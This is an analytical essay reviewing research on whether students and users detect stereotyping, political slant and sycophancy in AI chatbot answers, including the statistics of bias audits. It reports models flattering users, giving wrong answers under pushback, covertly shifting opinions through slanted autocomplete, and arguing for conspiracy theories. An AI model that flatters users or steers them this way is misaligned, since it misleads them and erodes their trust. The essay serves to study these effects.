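Research on vision shows that people can detect more than they report when asked whether they noticed something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 25,000 people online. In one, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared unannounced at the side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were told there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is roughly the result we would expect if a quarter of them knew the side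 and the rest guessed.

A later experiment in the series included people who were shown no extra shape. Of these, 7.2% said that they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who were shown one. The researchers needed both percentages to calculate c, and the resulting value of 0.45 means that people were cautious about reporting. A biased paragraph is unlike a red line, since a student can read every word and still not recognise the bias, but the reluctance to say "yes, something was odd" could well carry over.

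Readers may also sense a problem in a text without being sure enough to act on it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated arguments that generalised hastily from a few cases as fairly logical, but they were less confident in those ratings. The same paper cites earlier work in which people rated slightly hallucinated texts as accurate, again with lower confidence. A confidence rating picks up some of this doubt, whereas a report button would record these readers as having missed the problem completely.

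Asking a direct question after the unprompted task, such as which of two passages was slanted, can reduce the ambiguity. But researchers also need to ask a comparable question of students who saw only sound answers, because some people will name a flaw whenever asked for one.

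## Stereotyped answers: what students see and what one answer cannot show

Asking students which of two passages was slanted works only if the slant is visible in one of them, as stereotyping sometimes is. For a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, Dao showed people a chatbot's reply to a request for help with an essay on great worldwide leaders, past and present. The reply named George Washington, Winston Churchill, Abraham Lincoln, Steve Jobs, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Anyone who recognises the names can see, without a second answer for comparison, that all six are white men and five are American.

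The career plans in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues are harder to judge. A plan that praises a woman's warmth and recommends a caring job may suit her well. The bias shows when her plan is compared with the one for a man with the same biography, but a student who has only her plan can't do this, however carefully they read it.

Students can sometimes see only part of the bias in an answer. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, collected AI feedback on school essays, including a suggestion to explain how community service could benefit "girls like us". A girl who got that comment from a chatbot might well find it odd, but from that one answer she would have little chance of noticing that the feedback focused more on evidence and reasoning when the prompt described the writer as male.

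### How an audit works

Researchers look for such differences with an audit, in which they send a model many prompts that differ in one detail and compare the answers. Tan and colleagues used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). They told four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, to act as an English teacher and write comments that would help the student revise. They then ran the same essays again, each time adding one sentence about the student to the instructions, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is White". Because the essays stayed the same, any consistent difference in the comments had to come from the added sentence.

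The researchers then calculated how much more likely each word was to appear in one set of feedback than in the other. They kept words that occurred at least 30 times and whose difference was too large to attribute to chance, dropped those that only one model tended to use, and took the top 20 for each label. Feedback for students labelled as English language learners included words like "spelling", "verb" and "apostrophe" more often than feedback with no label, and "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. Feedback for students labelled as Black included "powerful" and "excellent" more often than feedback for students labelled as white, and "unclear" less often.

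Excluding very common words and words from the essay topic, about 5 in every 100 words of unlabelled feedback came from the English-learner list, compared with nearly 9 in labelled feedback. The share from the list for Black students rose from 1 in 100 to 3. Some of this increase comes from the method, because the researchers chose words that were more common in the labelled feedback and then counted them in the same feedback. But even if the whole increase were real, a student whose comments contained nine such words instead of five would have no reason to suspect bias, particularly if the essay did have spelling mistakes. The researchers' word lists became stable only at about 300 essays per label.

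Some of this may not be bias. A good teacher might well give more language help to someone who is learning English. The prompt also asked for comments that suited "the student's needs" and gave only one fact about the student, so the model had reason to use it. When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A university student who pastes an essay into a chatbot without describing herself probably gets a weaker version of these effects, if any. But even if she doesn't describe herself, Education Week (2026) points out that learning-management systems may include background details, and that a model won't disregard an irrelevant one, such as a Spanish-sounding name, as a teacher can.

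### Separating bias from chance

Two different answers don't prove bias, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025) therefore used repeated prompts, asking a model to decide which of two pupils should win a maths award. Both pupils had the same total score on 20 questions, and the only hint of their race was a first name such as Latoya or Susan. The study presented each pair of answer sheets four times, swapping the names between the sheets and reversing the order of the names, so that neither a better-looking sheet nor first place in the prompt could favour one group. Over 2,000 prompts, an unbiased model should have picked each group about half the time when it made a choice.

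GPT-3.5 picked the pupil with the typically Black name in 1,061 of the 1,596 cases where it made a choice (66.5%). GPT-4 declined to choose in 72% of cases. When it did choose, it picked the Black-named pupil 51.3% of the time, a difference from half that could easily be due to chance. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its choice was not much use, since it took back the choice in more than 90% of cases. One reply gave Mary "a higher total score of 10 compared to Latonya's score of 10".

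GPT-3.5 also leaned the opposite way from what most people would look for. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, found something similar in explanations, the most common thing students ask for. They described a student to a model by a single characteristic, such as sex, income or disability. The model either chose one of several ready-made explanations at different levels or wrote its own. The researchers measured the difficulty of the explanations the models wrote with readability formulas, which convert features such as sentence and word length into a US school grade.

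When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave female students easier ones than male students, and disabled students harder ones than non-disabled students. When it wrote the explanations itself, both patterns reversed. Across all the models, the gaps were largest for income and smallest for sex and race. Weissburg and colleagues standardised the scores within each group of characteristics, so the results show who got the harder text but not how many grades harder it was. A student who gets too easy an explanation just sees a clear, friendly text, and might even prefer it.

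An audit also needs to check whether a difference between names persists when the wording of the prompt changes trivially. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, gives the example of a user who types "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and how often ChatGPT used each meaning depended on whether the user's stored name was Ashley or Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

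Eloundou and colleagues counted the pairs of answers that followed a harmful stereotype and subtracted those that reversed it, to allow for chance. For random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was higher for open-ended tasks and passed 2% for story-writing with GPT-3.5. Broader differences, such as simpler language for one group, appeared only across several thousand chats. The researchers warn that such biases could reinforce stereotypes overall "even if they are undetected by any single user". OpenAI was auditing its own products, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same private chats, but the low rate per answer is plausible for ordinary requests like fixing code.

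*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a smaller test of an AI assistant that drafts education plans for children with special needs. The recommended support differed with the child's stated race. But any change to the input, even to the spacing, changed the plan, so some of the differences may have come from the change in text rather than from race. In a comparison that also matters for students, the paper says that a trained expert should find hallucinations in such a plan more obvious than racial differences, which are "harder to detect in a single generation".

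A mark gives a student even less evidence to judge by than a comment does. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score essays by American school students and, in a separate session, guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. Its guesses were right 82% of the time on average over six topics, while calling every writer native would have been right 92% of the time. The best evidence that GPT-4o could tell the two groups apart comes from the one topic with many non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time and calling every writer native would have been right 75% of the time.

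For writers whose background GPT-4o guessed correctly, its scores differed from those of trained human raters by about 0.2 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a scale from 1 to 6. For the other writers there was hardly any gap. Gender made little difference. The gap between native and non-native speakers doesn't prove that GPT-4o marked people by their background, since essays in recognisably non-native English may simply be harder to score. A student who gets a 3 has no way of knowing that the model is less accurate for writers like her.

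All the models in these audits date from 2024 or earlier, so the size and direction of the biases may well be different today. Whatever the model, biases are just as hard to see from one answer.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose a physics student asks a chatbot for practice problems, each about one person, and thinks half of the people should be women. If the model writes about men 70% of the time, how many problems would she have to count to find out?

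Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a lean where there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding one that exists. These are the default settings in Stata's *power oneproportion*, a command in a widely used statistics package. Call the fair share p₀, the real share p₁ and the number of answers n. If the model is fair, the share that the student observes will lie within 1.96√(p₀(1−p₀)/n) of p₀ about 95% of the time, so only a share outside that range counts as evidence. If the real share is p₁, and p₁ is above p₀, the observed share will exceed p₁ − 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁)/n) about 80% of the time. The sample is just big enough when this point coincides with the upper end of the fair range. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula in the *One-Sample Proportion Calculator*, which cites a 1981 textbook by Fleiss:

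n = [1.96√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.7, this is (0.980 + 0.385)² / 0.04, or 47 after rounding up.

| Real split | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 80/20 | 20 |
| 70/30 | 47 |
| 60/40 | 194 |
| 55/45 | about 780 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. A student might see 47 practice problems in a term, though she is unlikely to tally the answers, and she won't see 780.

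Students who judge bias from a handful of answers can err in both directions. If a model were equally likely to choose a man or a woman for each problem, about a third of sets of ten would still contain at least seven people of the same sex, so a student who objected whenever she saw such a split would raise many false alarms. With the 70/30 model, about 15% of sets of ten would have no more men than women, and a student who got one of those would see nothing wrong.

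The formula also understates how many answers a student needs. It assumes that answers are independent, but ten examples within one answer are not, because the earlier examples influence the later ones. It also assumes that she knows the fair share. An audit that compares two groups, as most of those above do, needs about twice as many answers in each group as the formula gives.

The same arithmetic applies to published audits. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* collected 360 stories from GPT-3.5 about a day in the life of someone in one of nine occupations, with ten stories for each occupation in each of four countries. Ten stories can establish only a very uneven split, 9 to 1 or worse. Pooling the countries gives 40 stories per occupation, which is nearly enough to detect a 70/30 split. In the maths award test, GPT-4 made only 567 choices, enough for a good chance of detecting a 56/44 split. A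 smaller bias could still exist despite the finding of "no detectable bias".

Students could get around the problem by pooling their answers. Forty students who each sent the same prompt 20 times would have 800 answers between them. Software can also do some of the counting. In *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written lessons for tutors by measuring how strongly words for different groups are associated with other words. The word sets their software extracted agreed almost perfectly with sets people had picked by hand, with a correlation of 0.993. This reduces the manual work in an audit, but it doesn't show whether a reader would notice the same associations.

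### The Hasselt experiment

There is little direct evidence on whether students recognise stereotyping. The two closest experiments, Dao's thesis and the one by Hossain and colleagues, do not give a good measure of how well students tell biased answers from fair ones. Evidence on teachers also seems to be scarce. *Detecting Gender Stereotypes in Scratch Programming Tutorials* (2025), a study of lessons in a children's programming language, describes educators' ability to identify gender bias in AI-written material as unexplored, and sets out to have educators assess some of this material.

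Dao ran an online survey over six days in spring 2025. Dao calls the 270 participants students, though their ages ranged from 18 to 67, with a median of 23. Each saw a screenshot of the essay request and the list of six leaders, and one of four warnings. Two warnings described what students gain by spotting AI bias, and two described what they risk by missing it. Within each pair, one warning was about the student's current studies and the other about a future in which AI influences important decisions.

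Participants first rated how useful and reliable the answer was. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that "this AI tool" reinforces traditional gender stereotypes, favours certain racial or ethnic groups, and favours certain professions. Average agreement was 4.58 for gender, 4.71 for race and 4.63 for profession.

These ratings are close to the midpoint of 4, which is a weak reaction to a list of six white men that came with a warning about bias. The standard deviation was about 1.5, so if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of the participants chose the midpoint or disagreed for each statement.

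These answers do not show that nearly half of them missed the bias. Some may have thought that Washington, Churchill and Lincoln belong in any essay about great leaders, which is a defensible standard. Others may have taken the statements literally, as claims about the tool, and one answer is poor evidence about a tool. A participant who saw that all six leaders were men, but chose 4 because a single list proves little, would have reasoned correctly and still been scored as someone who barely noticed. The questions also left out nationality, which was the most obvious mismatch with the request. The student had asked for worldwide leaders and got five Americans and a Briton.

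The warnings about losses produced higher ratings on all three questions.

| Kind of bias | Average after a loss warning | Average after a gain warning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.95 | 4.20 | below 0.001 |
| Race | 4.98 | 4.42 | 0.002 |
| Profession | 4.82 | 4.43 | 0.025 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of warning had the same effect.)

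In places the thesis attributes the higher ratings to the gain warnings, but its data coding, averages and conclusions all point to the loss warnings, so that is very likely the right reading. The comparison between present and future consequences is harder to interpret. It showed a clear difference only for race (p = 0.023), and there the thesis contradicts itself about which group gave the higher ratings.

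Even the loss effect is hard to interpret. In one of the loss warnings, participants read that they "might unknowingly rely on incorrect or unfair information", which comes close to telling them that the answer is unfair. There was no unbiased answer for comparison, so the higher ratings needn't mean better detection. There was also no group without a warning, so the loss warnings may have raised the ratings, the gain warnings may have lowered them, or both. For the same reason, the averages of 4.58 to 4.71 don't show how students react to such a list when nobody has mentioned bias, though they would probably react less.

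Participants rated their familiarity with AI at 5.02 out of 7 and their familiarity with AI bias at 3.83. Dao suggests that this gap in knowledge may explain why they gave the answer moderate ratings. That may be right, but Dao doesn't test whether participants who felt more familiar with AI bias also saw more bias in the list. The data are public, so someone could test this.

### Why nobody noticed anything unusual

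Hossain and colleagues gave students no warning. After the students had written their career plans, a survey asked those who had worked with AI whether they had noticed anything unusual in its suggestions. None of the 42 who had used the stereotyping model said yes, although 71% of their essays recommended a job that fitted the stereotype for the person's gender. The share was 45% for essays written without AI and 39% for those written with the neutral model. The 42 students rated the AI's influence on their career recommendation at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the 3.71 in the neutral group.

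None of the 42 students detected the stereotyping, and the study's design made that result likely. Each student wrote about one person, so nobody could compare a man's plan with a woman's. Nineteen wrote about a man, and for men the stereotyping model's language was almost the same as the neutral model's. Only the 23 who wrote about a woman had much to notice. Even if 12% of students in that position would notice the stereotyping, about one in twenty groups of 23 would include none of them.

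Those 23 students could in principle have seen that the model was passing over the woman's achievements, because the researchers had balanced each biography between achievement and warmth. But the survey asked about anything "unusual", and a reader who has often seen women described as warm and cooperative has no reason to find another example unusual. Asking what the model had left out might have produced a different result.

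None of the 41 students with the neutral model reported anything unusual either. Because neither group reported anything, the experiment can't distinguish students who saw nothing from students who would speak up only if they were very sure.

The essays suggest that the students didn't simply copy what they were given. When the researchers had the models write plans without students, 59% of the neutral model's sentences about women were about achievement or independence, compared with 29% of the stereotyping model's. In the students' essays, the figures were 64% and 48%, so the gap was about half as large. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as partial resistance, but the gap would also have shrunk if students had written some sentences themselves without resisting the model's stereotypes.

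They also cite an experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) in which German-language AI suggestions for peer reviews did not introduce gender bias into students' writing. The suggestions themselves had no measurable bias, so the students had none to notice or repeat.

### Which stereotypes people notice

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, participants mentioned gender stereotypes more than any other kind of bias, and some had also seen bias against non-binary people. One participant had been given descriptions of female chief executives that included "beautiful dress" and "grace", and descriptions of male ones that included "leadership". This participant had seen both sets of descriptions, but the answer about women might have stood out by itself, because a dress is an odd thing to mention when describing an executive.

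The participants were ChatGPT users in general, not a sample of students. They found bias more apparent when their prompts were vague or concerned gender or race. One observed that a vague prompt leaves the model to fill in the details. Others hadn't encountered bias themselves but knew about it from friends or Reddit.

In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026), 414 adults recruited online wrote short stories, some of them with word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. For some stories the suggestions followed stereotypes, such as "he" for a doctor, and for others they went against them. People overrode the suggestions that went against stereotypes much more often than those that followed them. Even when every suggestion went against stereotypes, no scenario produced a majority of stories that did. People may override a word without judging it to be biased, and some may simply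 have had a male doctor in mind. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that readers see a stereotyped word as normal and scrutinize it less.

Noticing unfairness doesn't guarantee a fairer decision either. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which people decided on loan applications with help from a biased AI. When the AI's explanations openly showed the role of gender, people were more likely to notice the unfairness, but their decisions became less fair overall. Giving people more explicit information about the AI's biases reduced this problem.

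Dao cites a 2024 paper by Celiktutan and colleagues in which participants recognised age, gender and race bias more readily in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical. If students share this tendency, they may notice bias more readily in a chatbot's paragraph than in the same paragraph after they have worked it into an essay and think of it as their own.

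People can also find a good deal of bias when they look for it. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports on a competition called the Bias-a-Thon, in which 52 people tried to get biased answers out of chatbots with their own prompts. They submitted 75 prompts, with screenshots of the answers and explanations of the bias they saw. The researchers then tried the prompts on several models, and 53 of the 75 produced similar results. The biases fell into eight categories, including gender, race, age, disability, language and a historical preference for Western nations.

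The winning entry showed a bias in the models toward conventional good looks. The models consistently rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than one with acne, and a person with high cheekbones as more employable than one with low cheekbones. The entry was in effect a small audit, since it compared the models' ratings of two people who differed in one respect.

The competition shows that people without technical training can find biases that experts had overlooked. It doesn't measure how often they detect bias, because the contestants chose what to submit. The other 22 prompts didn't produce similar results when the researchers reran them. Some of the original answers may have been biased only by chance, and a contestant couldn't tell that from a single screenshot.

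## Political slant and flattery: influence that users do not notice

Readers can notice a political slant in a single answer if they know what it leaves out. Suppose a student preparing an essay on rent control asks a chatbot for arguments. There are six good arguments on each side, and the answer has room for five. If it gives four for rent control and one against, every sentence can be true and every source real. A student who already knows the twelve arguments will see the slant at once, but one who asked because she doesn't know them will see five reasonable points, and looking them up will only confirm them.

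### Slant without a false sentence

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 American adults discussed politics with GPT-3.5. Half were Democrats and half were Republicans, and the average age of the group was 39. The model had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical right US Republican", a "radical left US Democrat" or a neutral citizen, and to avoid words that would reveal its side.

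One Republican asked about multifamily zoning, which sets aside land for buildings with several homes, and leaned towards supporting it because it would help renters. The model, instructed to lean right, acknowledged this benefit and then listed opponents' objections, such as overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. The participant suggested that expensive buildings might not cause such problems. The next reply repeated the point about traffic and also mentioned strain on local infrastructure. The participant thanked the model for points they hadn't thought of, and went from "agree" to "strongly disagree". Opponents do make these objections, so a fact-checker would find little to correct, but the replies included no comparable list of arguments in favour.

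Slant can also come from framing, the choice of which aspect of a question to stress. In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money between public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. The right-leaning model's advice emphasised "the safety of our citizens", while the left-leaning model's advice emphasised equity and the most vulnerable residents. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the conversations and checked a sample of the labels by hand. The three versions of the model differed clearly in their framing but not significantly in their persuasion techniques. All three most often used appeals to values, oversimplified consequences, appeals to authority and repetition, so a student who had learned to watch for such techniques would have found them in the neutral model's advice too.

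### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own sentence

Autocomplete puts a model's words straight into a student's sentence, while in a chat window they stay separate until she copies or paraphrases them. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose autocomplete assistant favoured one answer were about twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without help.

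Some of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position and that most participants noticed neither the slant nor its influence on them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design in detail.

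In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 of about 24 words each, all favouring standardised tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing and got no suggestions. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a five-point scale, people who used the slanted assistant were nearly half a point closer to the position it favoured than people who wrote alone.

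The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so writing with the assistant must have contributed to the shift, and new information can't explain the whole of it. Dolan reports that the shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Williams-Ceci words this more cautiously, saying that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the average still shifted when they were counted. If attitudes did shift within this group, a student who rejects every suggestion could still be influenced by the assistant.

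In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how this happens. They had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that took one side and offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Right afterwards, the writers watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed the logs of 1,291 such sessions.

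Writers normally search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. With the assistant, a suggestion often arrived before they had finished thinking, so they stopped to decide whether they agreed with it. People can easily accept a sentence as true without asking whether they would have thought of it or what they would have written instead. Writers who agreed with a suggestion then elaborated on it in their own words. A topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had suggested text about it, even after Bhat and colleagues allowed for text the writer had accepted directly. Writers still felt in full control because they could change anything.

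Feeling in control of an essay is therefore poor evidence that it is free of the model's slant. A student can write most of the sentences and agree with all of them even when the assistant chose the topics.

### What "reasonable and balanced" can mean

In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, roughly three quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But when one participant typed "In my view", the assistant presented one side's legal argument as settled fact, completing the sentence with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

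The figure is still hard to turn into a miss rate. Someone who opposes the death penalty may well find that sentence reasonable, and the phrase covers two things at once. The comparison groups in the first experiment wrote alone or read the same one-sided arguments, so they don't measure how many people would call an even-handed assistant unbalanced. If a quarter would, the participants couldn't tell slanted suggestions from fair ones at all.

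### Warnings that did not help

The second experiment tested whether people would resist the slant if they knew about it. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks in advance to track how each person's views changed. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified crops or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. The researchers warned some people about its bias before writing and told others immediately afterwards.

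Participants again moved towards the assistant's position, while people who wrote without it did not. Neither kind of warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Williams-Ceci was surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. The experiments weren't designed to find out why writing changes attitudes, but she mentions three possible reasons. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have one side's arguments freshest in mind. In all three cases, people are persuaded by their own text or thoughts. They are warned to distrust the assistant, but by then the argument feels like their own. This explanation fits evidence cited in Dao's thesis that people recognise bias more readily in an algorithm's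 decisions than in their own.

The result concerns attitudes, though, not detection. A warning might lead more people to call the suggestions slanted without changing how far their opinions move. Other kinds of preparation may also work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success with brief teaching about AI. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each slanted suggestion to work.

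### How many people noticed a slanted chatbot

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked all participants whether the models they had used were "biased in any way", with four options from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Among those who had used a slanted model, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The share was the same for Democrats and Republicans.

Sensitivity (d′) also depends on how many people called the neutral model biased. The paper doesn't state that number, but it can be worked out from the appendix. Of the 299 participants, 104 judged their model wrongly. Of these, 87 had used a slanted model and missed the slant, so the other 17 must have called the neutral model biased.

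| | Called the model biased | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Used a slanted model | 101 | 87 |
| Used the neutral model | 17 | 94 |

The false-alarm rate is therefore only about 15%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.46. With groups of this size, the true d′ probably lies between 0.8 and 1.5. Someone with a d′ of 1.1 who talked to a slanted and a neutral model side by side would pick out the slanted one about 78% of the time.

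These adults were fairly good at telling slanted models from neutral ones, better than the 54% suggests, but they were reluctant to call a model biased. With the same skill and no leaning toward either answer, they would have flagged about 71% of the slanted models and 29% of the neutral ones. Fisher and colleagues treat the 54% as a sign that users may mistake a biased model for an impartial one. That is true of the 87 who missed the slant, but much of the problem seems to come from caution rather than an inability to see it.

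People probably detect bias less well in everyday use, because the study's question prompted them to think about bias and came after they had discussed several topics with a model that had radical instructions. A chatbot with a milder slant would be harder to catch. Some of the 17 false alarms may also have had a basis. On the two topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people without guidance from their party may simply have liked what they learned. A participant who suspected the model of promoting the policy could have been using a reasonable standard, even though the researchers had to count the answer as wrong.

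### Does noticing protect people?

The slanted models influenced people. Democrats who used the right-leaning one cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the left-leaning one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. In the opinion task, the slanted models had a significant effect in five of eight comparisons with the neutral model. In the other three, people may already have been close to the slanted model's position, or the neutral model may have changed their opinions just as much.

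Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in opinions or budgets between people who noticed the slant and people who missed it. They conclude that recognising bias did not reduce its influence, but acknowledge that the study may have been too small to tell.

A bigger problem is that the statistical model has one term for each chatbot but only a single term for noticing the bias. If noticing protected people, those with the left-leaning chatbot would end up further right than they otherwise would, and those with the right-leaning chatbot further left. The single term averages these opposite effects, so they would largely cancel out. Testing for protection requires letting each chatbot's effect differ between people who noticed and people who didn't. The null result is therefore weak evidence that noticing is useless.

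The study also reports that people who know more about AI are less susceptible. Among Democrats, those who rated their AI knowledge highly moved less towards the conservative position on conservative topics. But this estimate averages over all three versions of the model, including the neutral one, so it doesn't show that they resisted the slant. Adding AI knowledge to the analysis left the estimated influence of the slanted models almost unchanged.

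*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides some evidence that suspicion weakens a chatbot's influence when it openly tries to persuade. ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. The model was arguing for the consensus among academic economists and had instructions not to make anything up, so suspicion did harm here by making people more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

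People may also test a chatbot's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so there was no point in trying to change it. A student would still have a reason to argue back, which is to find out what the answer had left out.

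### Drafts that writers approve

Many students edit paragraphs drafted by a chatbot, which should let them remove anything they don't mean. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,501 British adults. Each participant gave opinions on three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

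Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly very little. The median similarity between the original and edited versions was 0.96, where 1 means identical. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

To readers, however, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, than the writers' own paragraphs did. The readers, more than 10,000 people other than the writers, did not know which paragraphs AI had helped to write. The researchers had left out the AI paragraphs that writers liked less than their own, so writers had accepted these distortions. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked writers how acceptable it would be for AI to make their views seem more extreme, the average rating was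 only 35 out of 100.

The researchers then tested 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge disclaimers before editing and again before choosing a version. One disclaimer read, "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The disclaimers had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it to their own. Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance of the possible distortions is unlikely to explain why people accept them.

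That seems right about ignorance in general, but a writer who knows that drafts tend to be more extreme may still not notice when a particular draft is. The 4.5 points are an average over thousands of ratings. A writer rereading one paragraph has no such average and may see only a clearer version of what they meant. The disclaimer warned writers that something might be wrong but didn't show them which words to change.

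### Flattery and the opposite error

Sycophancy poses a different detection problem because the output leans towards what the user already thinks. A student has little reason to suspect a model that agrees with her, and she may think it unfair when it disagrees, even if it is right.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 American adults discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. A mildly sycophantic version was instructed to be supportive and disagree only gently, and a strongly sycophantic version was instructed to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. The fourth version had no special instructions.

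The researchers also tested each version on factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The first row below shows how often each version's final answer was right. The other rows show results from the discussions with real people.

| | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after pushback | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
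| User's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| User's opinion became stronger | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| User's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

Users gave the lowest ratings to the objective version, which best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They gave it 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the version without special instructions.

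These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test. The objective version also differed in tone, so participants may have disliked that rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain measured liking and trust but didn't ask whether the models seemed biased, so their results only make it plausible that users see agreement as fairness and disagreement as bias. To measure that error, researchers would need to ask people with opposing views to judge the bias of the same answers.

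People can also give high ratings to a model that misleads them without flattering them. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. People rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. Feeling informed was therefore a poor guide to whether the information was true. Later corrections undid the change in belief, and the models were far less persuasive when the researchers told them to give only accurate information.

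Students are particularly likely to encounter sycophancy when they ask for feedback on their own work. Naveed and Fain compared a model's feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a comment from the user. When the user said they really liked the work, the model without special instructions gave more positive feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. When the user said they had written it, the figure was 79.5%. If the comments made no difference, both figures would be about 50%.

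A student who pastes in her essay and mentions that she wrote it sees only the kinder feedback. As in the audits of stereotyped feedback, the bias appears when responses are compared, and she has only one. She could get another by submitting the essay in a new chat without saying it is hers, although the two responses could also differ by chance.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two short emails and revised them using a model's comments. Softer feedback did not measurably harm the finished emails. All four versions helped people improve by about 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5, and the final scores hardly differed. A short email, such as a complaint about headphones, leaves less to criticise than a term paper, so the result may not hold for long essays.

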